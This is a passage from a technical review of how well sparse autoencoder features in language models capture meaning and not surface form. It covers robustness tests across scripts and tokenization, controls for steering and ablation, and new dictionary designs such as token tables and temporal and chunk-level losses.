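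The study suggests that features work best on the forms most common in training data. In a large public web crawl, 40% to 45% of pages are mainly in English, 6% to 7% in Russian, and less than 0.3% in Serbian, with Latin script more common than Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the order this explanation predicts, but three languages are too few to test it. Miss rates also depend on model size. In the last layer tested of Gemma-3-1B, features missed 49% of the Serbian Latin sentences and 58% of the Cyrillic ones, but only 6% of the English paraphrases.

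### Why romanised text gave a different result

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the Serbian results. They converted text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Japanese into Latin letters and compared the features associated with each language before and after. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English features was close to zero.

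The main difference is which features they compared. To qualify, a feature had to fire in at least 98% of the examples in some language, on at least 10% of the tokens, and mainly in one language or a few. A feature for mice or elections can't fire in 98% of ordinary sentences, so this rule selects detectors of a language or script and excludes nearly all features for particular concepts. These detectors unsurprisingly change with the alphabet, but other features could still follow the content.

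The cutoff also exaggerates the separation. Verma and colleagues selected features separately for native and romanised text, then compared the two lists. A feature that fired in 98.5% of the native examples and 97.5% of the romanised ones could appear on the first list but not the second, although its behaviour hardly changed.

The romanised text is also less natural than Serbian in either script, because an automatic converter produced it and people seldom write Japanese or Hindi in quite that form. Verma and colleagues tested comprehension by having the models translate the romanised text into English. Llama-3-8B's translations from romanised Russian scored 0.67 for similarity to reference translations, against 0.75 from the native script, so poor comprehension can't explain the low overlap for Russian. For Japanese the score fell from 0.67 to 0.14, so the model may not have understood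 the romanised text.

Layer depth may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *RomanLens* (2025) read the activations of intermediate layers as if they were predictions of the next word. When models translated into languages with non-Latin scripts, the target words emerged one or two layers earlier if the models had to write the translation in Latin letters. The paper proposes that romanised forms link shared concepts to the language-specific stage near the output, though it found no such link for Chinese. The Serbian results show a similar pattern, with shared meaning peaking in the lower-middle layers and the Cyrillic disadvantage growing towards the final layers. A researcher should therefore test a feature at its own layer rather than rely on results from another.

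### Layout, markup, capitals and tokenization

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made six kinds of change to 1,000 English prompts and measured the feature overlap between the original and changed prompts in 27 dictionaries from eight models. The overlap was 0.78 after replacing a minor word and 0.69 after adding punctuation. In their examples, the replacement changes the name Maya to Olivia, while the added comma doesn't change the meaning, so the features do not simply track how much the meaning changes. Wrapping the prompt in a format such as "Prompt: ..." lowered the overlap to 0.38.

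That last figure may have little to do with layout. Putting an irrelevant sentence before the prompt also gave 0.38, and adding an instruction gave 0.39, so any preceding text might have the same effect. A control with a plain prefix of equal length would separate the effect of layout from that of added text. None of the six settings uses unrelated prompts, so we can't tell how far 0.38 is above chance. Also, 15 of the 27 dictionaries come from models with at most a billion parameters.

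The changes were systematic, however. Mei and Ma selected features that shifted in the same direction under several versions of a change, and these features shifted the same way under new versions 95% of the time. For the format wrapper, 77% of the total shift in these features was a decrease in strength, which would show up as misses. They also trained two classifiers on dictionary features to recognise harmful prompts, and the six kinds of change reversed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifications.

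A single feature can be more stable than the whole list. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Five variations of the prompt template made little difference to those features or to a probe on the raw activations.

Researchers can also look for layout features directly. *SteerRM* (2026) did this in reward models, which score answers and whose scores developers use to train other models. It compared matched answers with and without Markdown, the markup for bold text and bullet points, and averaged each feature's strength over the ordinary tokens of an answer. It classed features as format features if they were consistently much stronger with Markdown. If a "refund request" feature ranks high on such a list, it may well be responding to layout rather than to refund requests.

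Changing the tokenization is an even stricter test, because the characters stay the same. The word "wait" is normally one token, but a researcher can split it into "wa" and "it", or into single letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes how to sample randomly from all possible splits of a text. For testing a feature, it is better to split only the suspected cue, since randomly splitting a whole passage breaks up nearly every word. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models understand unusual splits, although those without instruction training do not continue such text fluently. Neither paper studied dictionary features. If a feature stops firing when "wait" is split, it probably depends on the token. A feature that still fires may be detecting the word under any tokenization, so passing this test is weak evidence that it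 responds to meaning.

Capitalisation is the easiest change to make, but it can change meaning or tone. "Polish" and "polish" are different words, as are "US" and "us", and text in all capitals can suggest anger. Such cases need a separate check or should be left out of the test.

### Writing and checking the renderings

Each rendering should change only one thing, so that if the feature doesn't fire, there is one likely cause. For paraphrases, the instructions in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* are a good starting point. They require the language model to keep the length within 30% of the original, preserve the strength of every claim so that "may" does not become "will", and leave names, numbers and technical terms unchanged. Keeping those terms protects the meaning, but a feature that only detects a name would still pass. To expose a surface feature, the paraphrase should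 also avoid the feature's top tokens, as the paraphrases that stopped reasoning features from firing did.

An automatic similarity check is not enough to confirm that a paraphrase keeps its meaning. Native speakers corrected 88 Serbian paraphrases that had all passed such a check, and 74 of them had errors of meaning. Validators judged meaning and naturalness separately, and the rule for settling disagreements was fixed before anyone saw the corrections. The corrected sentences stayed in the data with a mark, so that miss rates could be compared with and without corrections. A script can change layout and markup, and a reader then only has to confirm that the change did not affect the meaning.

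Another option is to have a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's top examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated ten per feature and counted how many activated it. In a dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had labels that scored at least 0.9, and 82 of these (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts. Human judges who did not know each text's source rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries. This method takes little effort and finds texts that a feature misses, but the generated texts may repeat the cues in the examples, so a feature that only detects a word can still score perfectly.

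### Where to read the feature and how to compute intervals

The choice of which token positions to check can create or hide a miss. A feature that fires on the word "mice" may be inactive at the final full stop, so checking only the last token would count a miss even though the feature had detected the concept. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the text avoids this, but longer renderings then have more chances to activate the feature by accident. The English sentences average 26 tokens and the Serbian Cyrillic ones 45, so a feature that fires by accident on 0.2% of tokens would activate on about 5% of the English sentences and 9% of the Cyrillic ones.

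A test for a monitor should use the same rule as the monitor. For comparing layouts, the cleanest method is to keep one phrase identical in every version and read its last token, as Mei and Ma did. Only changes before that token can affect the reading, so closing asterisks after a bold phrase, for instance, have no effect. Recording the encoder's value before the threshold also helps, because it shows whether the feature weakened slightly or disappeared.

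The miss rates at layer 53 rest on 1,392 pairs but only 555 features. Pairs with the same feature tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. The remedy is a clustered bootstrap:

1. Draw features at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Include all the sentences belonging to each drawn feature, and count a feature twice if it was drawn twice.
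3. Compute the miss rate for each rendering, and any ratio between renderings, from that same draw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For Serbian Cyrillic at layer 53, clustering the pairs by feature gives an interval of 30.7% to 38.6%, whereas treating them as independent would give about 32% to 37%. At layer 16, where the 1,072 pairs come from 287 features, the clustered interval is almost three times as wide as the one that assumes independence.

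A study may need to resample sentences as well as features, because one bad translation affects every feature tested on it. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, features missed corrected Serbian Cyrillic paraphrases 3.4 percentage points more often than accepted ones. The interval for this difference excluded zero when the study resampled features but included zero when it resampled sentences. Reporting both intervals shows whether a result depends on a few features or on a few texts.

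With about 2.5 sentences per feature, these data can describe a population of features but are too few to judge any one of them. Judging a single feature takes many source passages that contain the concept, each in every rendering, and researchers should resample whole passages, keeping all versions of a passage together. If the feature fails to activate on 10 of 100 passages in one rendering, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

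## Testing what changes when the feature is edited

Showing that a feature fires on "No, go back to step two" as well as on "wait" tests only what activates it. The encoder determines when the feature fires, but the feature's effect depends on its direction and on how later layers respond to that direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly influence the output in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, and they found that few do both strongly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a feature's strength in Claude 3 Sonnet predicted the effect of removing it much less well than a direct estimate of its influence on the output did. To learn what a feature does, a researcher has to change its strength and compare the outputs.

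### Changing one feature and nothing else

Removal sets a feature's strength to zero, and amplification multiplies its strength. Amplification has no effect on an inactive feature, but steering adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active, so amplification and steering test different things.

Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the activation, $\mathbf{z}$ for the feature strengths and $\mathbf{D}$ for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The reconstruction $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$ leaves an error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z})$. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that changes the strengths to $\mathbf{z}'$ and puts the error back:

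$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{D}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

Removing a feature with strength 5 then subtracts 5 times its direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

If the researcher instead replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}'$, the model also loses the error $\mathbf{e}$, so the change in its output combines the effects of the edit and the lost error. The error can be largest where the edit matters. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries that explained over 98.8% of the variance in held-out activations. In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the norm of the error on tokens of personal data was 39% of the activation's norm. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction there could change the output even with no feature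 edited. A null edit, with $\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z}$, reveals this problem. It has no effect under the formula above, so any change it causes in another set-up comes from the reconstruction.

Even when the error is kept, the model may never produce the edited activation on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two components, one that correlated with the concept but had no influence on the output, and another that could influence the output but was normally inactive. Patching along this direction passed the signal from the first component to the second, which changed the answer by a route that the unedited model did not use.

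### When the model only writes the word

Pushing on a "wait" feature makes the model write "wait". If the researcher measures backtracking by counting that word, the feature passes automatically.

Such measures are common. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) detects self-reflection from a list of keywords, and "wait" accounted for about 97% of the cases it found in outputs of a DeepSeek-R1 model. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts a solution as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "Hmm" and "Actually". *ReflCtrl* (2025) used keywords to separate reflection steps from other reasoning steps. Its steering cut tokens in reflection steps by 75% to 85% and tokens in other steps by 34% to 44%. But a direction that only suppressed the keywords would also lower the reflection count, because a step that rechecks a sum without using a keyword is grouped with the other steps.

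The word "wait" also accompanies more than one behaviour. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before and after the model's probability for its answer jumps. Before the jump, the model is usually extending or reconsidering its reasoning, and after it, the model is usually double-checking.

A language-model judge improves on the word count only if it ignores loosely related words. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a judge marked text as "evil" when steering had only produced words such as "cold" and "sad". Wang and colleagues told their judge not to reward lexical copying and to score coherence separately from movement towards the concept.

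A more reliable approach keeps the edit fixed and changes the form of the answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, did this using steering directions computed from contrasting examples rather than from a dictionary. The model had to classify behaviour as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). Steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the contrasting one by 4.63. They then reassigned the letters, so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo, and applied the same directions. The letters that had originally stood for the target classes still gained 3.07, while the classes themselves lost 0.97. In all five reassignments, the effect followed the old letters more than the meaning. A second dataset gave the same result overall, but in a third, on social judgements, the effect followed the meaning more. A gain measured in one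 answer format therefore cannot show whether an edit controls the letter or the meaning.

A feature that makes the model write the cue may also affect its reasoning. Troitskii and colleagues found that features active just before "wait" both predict the word and affect how the model reasons afterwards.

### Controls for an edit

Any large enough push changes a model's output, so the first comparison is with random directions of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) added two stricter controls. One recomputed the steering direction with shuffled labels, and the other matched how much each push disrupted unrelated prompts. All three controls had average effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real directions.

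One random direction is not enough as a control, because it can shift the measured outcome too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted it by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used 50 random directions per layer, and between 69% and 85% of them had no distinct effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected dictionary features.

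A random direction seldom points towards any particular word, so even a feature that only detects "wait" should have a larger effect. A stricter test compares the feature with a known surface feature, such as one for "but", that fires at the same rate, adding vectors of the same length at the same tokens. If the supposed backtracking feature produces no more genuine revisions than the "but" feature, it may have no effect beyond that of an ordinary connecting word.

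In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features together in Qwen3-1.7B. Seven of the 72 outputs, mostly recipes and instructions, kept their layout but filled it with placeholder codes. For comparison, they suppressed five other trios of features that were active on such texts, using pushes of the same combined length. None of those 360 outputs contained the codes, although many were damaged in other ways.

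A researcher can separate a behaviour from its cue words by masking those words before anyone scores the output. The researcher can also stop the model from writing them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) introduced this kind of blocking to shorten reasoning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes it as setting the scores of 17 listed words to minus infinity, so that the model can never choose them. The table combines blocking with steering. Its numbers are invented and show how many of 100 solutions genuinely revise an earlier step, as judged by a reader who sees them with the cue words masked.

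| | Cue words allowed | Cue words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20 | 15 |
| Steering, outcome 1 | 50 | 16 |
| Steering, outcome 2 | 50 | 42 |

In outcome 1, the revisions are real, but steering produces them almost entirely through the words. In outcome 2, most of the effect remains when the words are blocked, which is much better evidence that the feature promotes backtracking. The blocked list should include substitutes such as "hold on", or the model may switch to them.

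The last control is to measure performance on unrelated tasks. This would have helped interpret the steering test by Ma and colleagues, in which steering with two of three features lowered accuracy on a science quiz to below chance. Automatic checks for broken text can miss damage. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conditions, a standard detector of loops and very short outputs flagged nothing, but only 12 of 96 texts had normal word variety and no repeated five-word sequence.

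### One translation feature out of 22

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, show how few features may survive this kind of testing. They looked for features that make Google's Gemma models start translating, and used three stages:

1. They recorded activity on 98 examples at three positions, such as the token just before the source text. They kept features that fired in more than 60% of cases with an average strength above 10, up to 50 per position.
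2. They removed each feature and measured how the activation at the last token changed. A feature passed if a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance in these changes.
3. On 862 other examples, they set the feature to zero or doubled it at the last token of the prompt, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

They ran the first two stages in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 features passed both stages in all four settings, but only one behaved like a translation switch. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered COMET by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The same feature worked in all 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language they tested.

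COMET compares the output with a reference translation, so simply making the model write the word "translation" could not produce these gains. In the English-to-Chinese setting, 36% of the unedited outputs failed an automatic check for the target language. Doubling the feature reduced the failure rate to 22%, and removing the feature raised it to 53%. The feature therefore seems to affect whether the model starts translating more than which words the model chooses.

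Gemma 3 4B also happened to have 22 recurring features, and Nguyen and colleagues again single out one, but this result is less clear-cut. Six of the other features also improved the scores when doubled and lowered them when removed, in all four settings, though mostly by smaller amounts. Removing another feature lowered the scores by 10 to 20 points, a far larger effect than the chosen feature had, but doubling it also made the translations worse. "One of 22" therefore counts only features that met a particular pattern and size of effect, and some of the other 21 clearly influence the output.

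The check for side effects is also weak, because the model could barely summarize even before the edit. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature changed summarization scores by at most 0.014, but the unedited model scored only 0.007 to 0.131.

### Layer, strength and context

Ronge and colleagues tested public dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had little influence.

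The effect of strength was less predictable. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it mentioned tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee and health produced "coffee" at strength 5 but "hot tea" at 6. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin at every strength tested.

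Suppressing features in different contexts showed that some labels were wrong. Suppressing a feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", fires on the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The edit changed the word but kept the meaning, which supports reading this as a surface-form feature.

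These are selected examples, each a single output with a fixed random seed. Almost any small perturbation might cause a switch from baseball to soccer, and Ronge and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. The examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the effect of edit strength over many outputs. They edited a Gemma-2-2B feature labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. Without the edit, 97% of answers to questions about the model's interests contained disclaimers. Pushing the feature moderately downwards reduced this to 61%, and every answer was now written as "we", compared with 6% before. The text remained as varied as before. The label described where the feature fires but not this second effect. A screen of 50 features in Qwen3-1.7B found no other clean switch in style. This does not show that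 such switches are rare, because pushes strong enough to change that model's style also made its text repetitive.

### Suppressing personal data

Lee and colleagues tested whether suppressing a feature can stop a model from revealing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They trained three models on invented medical records and studied three layers of each, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. For each combination, they selected the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct data on 10 examples, then tested it on 50 others in nine formats.

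At token $t$, the edit adds $\alpha z_t \mathbf{d}$, where $z_t$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction and $\alpha = -2$. This goes beyond removal, which would need $\alpha = -1$, and pushes the feature's contribution to the negative of its original value. The control uses a random direction $\mathbf{r}$ of length 1:

$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \alpha\, m_t\, \mathbf{r}, \qquad m_t = \|z_t\,\mathbf{d}\|_2$$

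It therefore applies an edit of the same size at the same tokens. A second control replaces $\mathbf{r}$ with the directions of 20 other features from the same dictionary.

Seventeen of the 36 cases looked successful on log-probability alone. Only one of them also made the data rank clearly lower among the model's choices and had at least five times the effect of the random directions on both measures. Most of the other 16 passed the ranking test and failed only the comparison with random directions. Lowering the required ratio from five to two would add only two cases. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token for three of the cases involving names.

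| Model and layer | Selected feature | Random directions | Other features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |

The first row is the case that passed. In the second, the feature beat the random directions but not most features from its own dictionary, which shows why both controls are useful. In the passing case, accuracy on three unrelated question sets changed by at most one point, while in two failing cases it fell by 12 to 34 points.

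Lee and colleagues also chose candidates by how often they fired just before the personal data, and reported that 146 of 150 were indistinguishable from a random direction. Their criterion makes that result too easy to get. It compares how much of the model's advantage from seeing the data remains after each edit, and treats any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as no difference. If the random edit leaves an advantage of 2.5 and removing the feature leaves 1.5, the ratio is 0.6, so the feature would count as indistinguishable from random even though removing it left 40% less of the advantage than the random edit did.

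### Do interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Label scores might still help to choose a dictionary for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 dictionaries across three models, five designs and six sparsity levels. Their interpretability score was a form of detection score. Their steering score was the harmonic mean of a judge's ratings, from 0 to 2, for the concept, obedience to the instruction and fluency, so a zero on any one made the whole score zero.

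The two scores ranked about 65% of dictionary pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. This corresponds to a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.30, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The relation was strongest ($\tau$ = 0.54) among dictionaries with about 50 active features per token and disappeared in the least sparse ones.

The study then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain was close to zero (−0.07). However, a dictionary that starts with a low score can gain a large percentage and still steer worse than the others, so this correlation does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features.

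Dictionary steering has a poor reputation partly because of how features are selected. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports results close to those of LoRA, a common method of retraining a model with a small set of added weights, but still describes feature steering as "controlled damage". Neither the interpretability score nor the steering score separates form from meaning, so a feature labeled "the word *wait*" could score well on both.

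### Does failure to steer count against a semantic reading?

Whether a feature counts as semantic depends partly on the definition. Ronge and colleagues use one from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on the concept and changing it alters the concept's role in the output. A feature that never affects the output fails this definition, however well it tracks meaning, but it could pass the definition used for semantic features so far, which is based only on activity.

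A correctly interpreted feature can also fail to steer the output. It may mainly analyse the input, as many features do in the classification by Arad and colleagues, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong strength. Removing a feature can also have no visible effect because other features carry the same information. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, suppressing all three features ruined the recipes and instructions, but suppressing any one of them at the same setting left the text intact. Part of that difference comes from the larger combined push, but pushing a single feature about as hard as all three together produced the placeholder codes in only 1 of 90 outputs.

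If an edit fails to produce the expected change, that is weak evidence against the feature's semantic label but strong evidence against using that edit for control. The evidence against the label is stronger when the edit clearly works but changes only the wording, such as by swapping "coffin" and "casket". Even then, the edit shows how the feature affects the output, not what activates it.

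## Training dictionaries that set surface form apart

When few features in a dictionary pass these tests, searching longer may not help, because many of its features were fitted to short, frequent patterns during training. Researchers can change the training instead. One design represents single tokens in a table instead of in the features. Another trains some of the features so that their activations change little from one token to the next, and a third trains the dictionary to represent whole passages.

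### A table for single tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm tackled the imbalance in token frequencies by adding a table $\mathbf{T}$ to the decoder, with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The encoder stays the same. At token $t$, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{T}(t)$$

Each token's entry starts as a fraction of the activation the token produces without context, and training then adjusts it. A feature that fires on "Pier" and only reconstructs that token's usual activation no longer lowers the loss much, so the features can represent what the context adds.

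The table plays the same role as a method factor in the psychologists' models, except that psychologists have to infer the factor from correlations, whereas here the token is known. The division between table and features is still not unique. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that the trained tables kept about 40% to 60% of each token's context-free activation, depending on the model and layer.

A table entry can also contain meaning, just as Marsh found trait variance in factors labelled "method". The entry for "refund" includes whatever the model usually represents at that word. This leaves less for a refund-request feature to explain when the word appears, so the feature might fire weakly on the plainest requests. Researchers should therefore test such a feature on passages that contain the word as well as on paraphrases.

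In GPT-2 small, dictionaries with a table reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active features. They also reached the ordinary dictionaries' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. The comparison using the standard sparsity penalty was faulty because a mistake left the table untrained. A short test on Pythia-1.4B gave similar results. Replacing the activation at layer 12 with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 4.5% with a table and 7.6% without one.

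Better reconstruction does not make the features more semantic. As a more direct test, Dooms and Wilhelm ran each vocabulary token on its own and found that fewer than 5% of features in the new dictionaries responded to any of them. This test favours the new design because they built its table from isolated tokens. In a fairer test, they took each feature's strongest example and found the shortest ending of that text that still produced 90% of the feature's peak activation. More features needed at least three tokens in dictionaries with a table than in those without one.

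They also scored 20 features from each dictionary by hand, without knowing which dictionary a feature came from. The complexity scale runs from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics.

| Dictionary | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of active features | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Standard sparsity penalty | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Dooms and Wilhelm call these scores preliminary because the sample is small. The public GPT-2 dictionary they had studied earlier scored 2.5 without a table, so a table may add less to a well-trained dictionary than the matched pairs suggest.

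Many of the remaining features follow surface form. Dooms and Wilhelm classed only one of the first 25 features in one new dictionary, a feature for film storylines, as following an overall theme. Others respond to the second token of a word, to "in the" followed by any token, or to an article after punctuation. The table removes single tokens, and short sequences are the next easiest patterns to learn. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to sequences, but its size is already a problem. For Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a full table would hold nearly eight times as many numbers as a dictionary of 16,000 features. A table for only the most common tokens would be smaller.

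### Features that agree between neighbouring tokens

In the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", the subject is plant biology throughout, but a plural noun occurs only at "plants". Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues used this difference in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They reserve 20% of the features as a high-level block and leave the other 80% free. Write $\mathbf{z}_t$ for the strengths of the high-level block at token $t$, $\mathbf{f}_t$ for the strengths of all features, and $\mathbf{D}_H$ and $\mathbf{D}$ for the matching directions. The loss is

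$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{D}_H\mathbf{z}_t\|_2^2 + \|\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{f}_t\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}}$$

The first term makes the high-level block rebuild the activation alone as well as it can, and the second lets the free features fill in the rest. The contrastive term compares neighbouring tokens from $N$ different texts. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the block's strengths at the current token of text $i$ and those at the previous token of text $j$. Then

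$$q_i = \frac{e^{c_{ii}}}{e^{c_{i1}} + \dots + e^{c_{iN}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(\ln q_i + \ln q'_i\right)$$

where $q'_i$ is the same fraction with the two tokens' roles swapped. Suppose there are four texts, and the block's strengths at one token have a similarity of 0.8 to those at the previous token and 0.1 to those in each of the other three texts. The fraction is then 0.40, and its contribution to the loss is 0.91. If the block had the same strengths everywhere, the fraction would be 0.25 and the contribution 1.39. Features that never change are therefore no solution. The block has to stay similar within a text and differ between texts.

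Bhalla and colleagues trained these temporal dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and tested them with probes on exam questions. The probes predicted the subject of a question (semantics), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). The temporal dictionaries clearly beat two ordinary designs on semantics and context and lost little or nothing on syntax. They also reconstructed activations almost as well, explaining 75% of the variance in Gemma, against 75% and 76% for the ordinary designs. All three designs had the same average label score, 0.83, so nobody could have detected the difference from that score alone.

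The table shows how much the contrastive term in the loss changes probe accuracy in Pythia when the probe uses five features.

| Change to the training | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty on changes between neighbours instead of the contrastive term | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Contrast with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
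| Half of the features in the high-level block | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |

Contrasting with more distant tokens makes it easier to recognise the question but not its subject. The dictionary may therefore be learning what stays constant within one text, which is not necessarily a concept that recurs in other texts.

The two blocks do not separate form from meaning cleanly. Probes predicted part of speech about equally well from either block, so being in the high-level block does not show that a feature is semantic. In their census, Wang and colleagues counted features with a stable meaning that no surface rule explains. These made up 16.8% of features in a temporal dictionary and 17.2% in an ordinary one. They did not report the blocks separately, so the temporal loss may have gathered semantic features into one block without increasing their number.

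The high-level features may also stay active too long. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features from an earlier text kept firing in later ones. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context. That may be true, but a monitor using these features would still raise false alarms in the later texts.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns how quickly each feature should change and keeps a running state for it. In joined texts, the similarity between states of the slow features was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, compared with a gap of 0.14 for the temporal dictionary's high-level block. Some of this advantage comes from accumulation alone, because the running state combines many tokens while the temporal block describes one at a time.

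### Encoding a passage instead of a token

A chunk-level dictionary describes the average activation of a passage. Suppose a word detector has a strength of 10 on one token of a 128-token passage, and a topic has a strength of 1 on every token. In the average, the word contributes about 0.08 and the topic contributes 1, so reconstruction now depends much more on the topic than on the word.

Wang and colleagues took two neighbouring passages, A and B, from the same document and ran the model on each separately, so that neither activation contained information from the other passage. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ for the averages and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\cdot)$ for the dictionary's output, they compared two main losses:

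$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mean}} = \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B\|_2^2 + \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_B) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A\|_2^2\right)$$

The first design, Mean-Chunk, rebuilds the passage it encodes, including any wording or formatting that survives averaging. The second, Cross-Chunk, predicts the neighbouring passage, so a word that appears in only one of the two passages is of little use. Both losses also include a small term that revives inactive features. A third design, Joint-Chunk, does both tasks and uses half of its features for the prediction.

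The Mean-Chunk design doubled the share of features passing the census, from 17.2% to 34.8%, though about two thirds still failed. The 95% intervals are about 15% to 20% and 32% to 38%, so the random choice of features cannot explain the difference.

### Backtracking without "wait"

Wang and colleagues also tested whether features could detect backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning without the usual cue words. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model, wrote 500 passages for each kind. In each dictionary, the team chose the feature that best separated 400 of the backtracking passages from the other kinds and from ordinary text, and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. DeepSeek then rewrote the other 100 backtracking passages in two ways. One version kept the backtracking but removed the cue words, and the other kept cue words and the topic but contained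 no backtracking.

Mean-Chunk's feature fired on 66% of the passages without cue words, while the features from the ordinary and temporal dictionaries each fired on less than 5%. This is strong evidence that the ordinary and temporal features depended on words, but weaker evidence that Mean-Chunk's feature tracks backtracking. The rewriting targeted words that activated the token-level features, removing them from one version and keeping them in the other, but nobody removed the cues that Mean-Chunk's feature might depend on. It could respond to any story in which someone meets an obstacle. A stricter negative example would describe a person who meets an obstacle and keeps to the original plan.

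Mean-Chunk's miss rate is still 34% on these passages. On the original passages, the temporal dictionary detected the most on average across the five kinds of reasoning, so features that rely on cues can work well when the cues are present.

Wang and colleagues scored each dictionary on the two rewritten versions by averaging the share of reasoning it detected without cues and the share of cue-only passages it rejected. Across all five kinds of reasoning, the ordinary dictionary scored 46.6%, the temporal one 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk 59.2% to 64.0%. A feature that never fires would score 50%, so Joint-Chunk did only moderately better than no detector.

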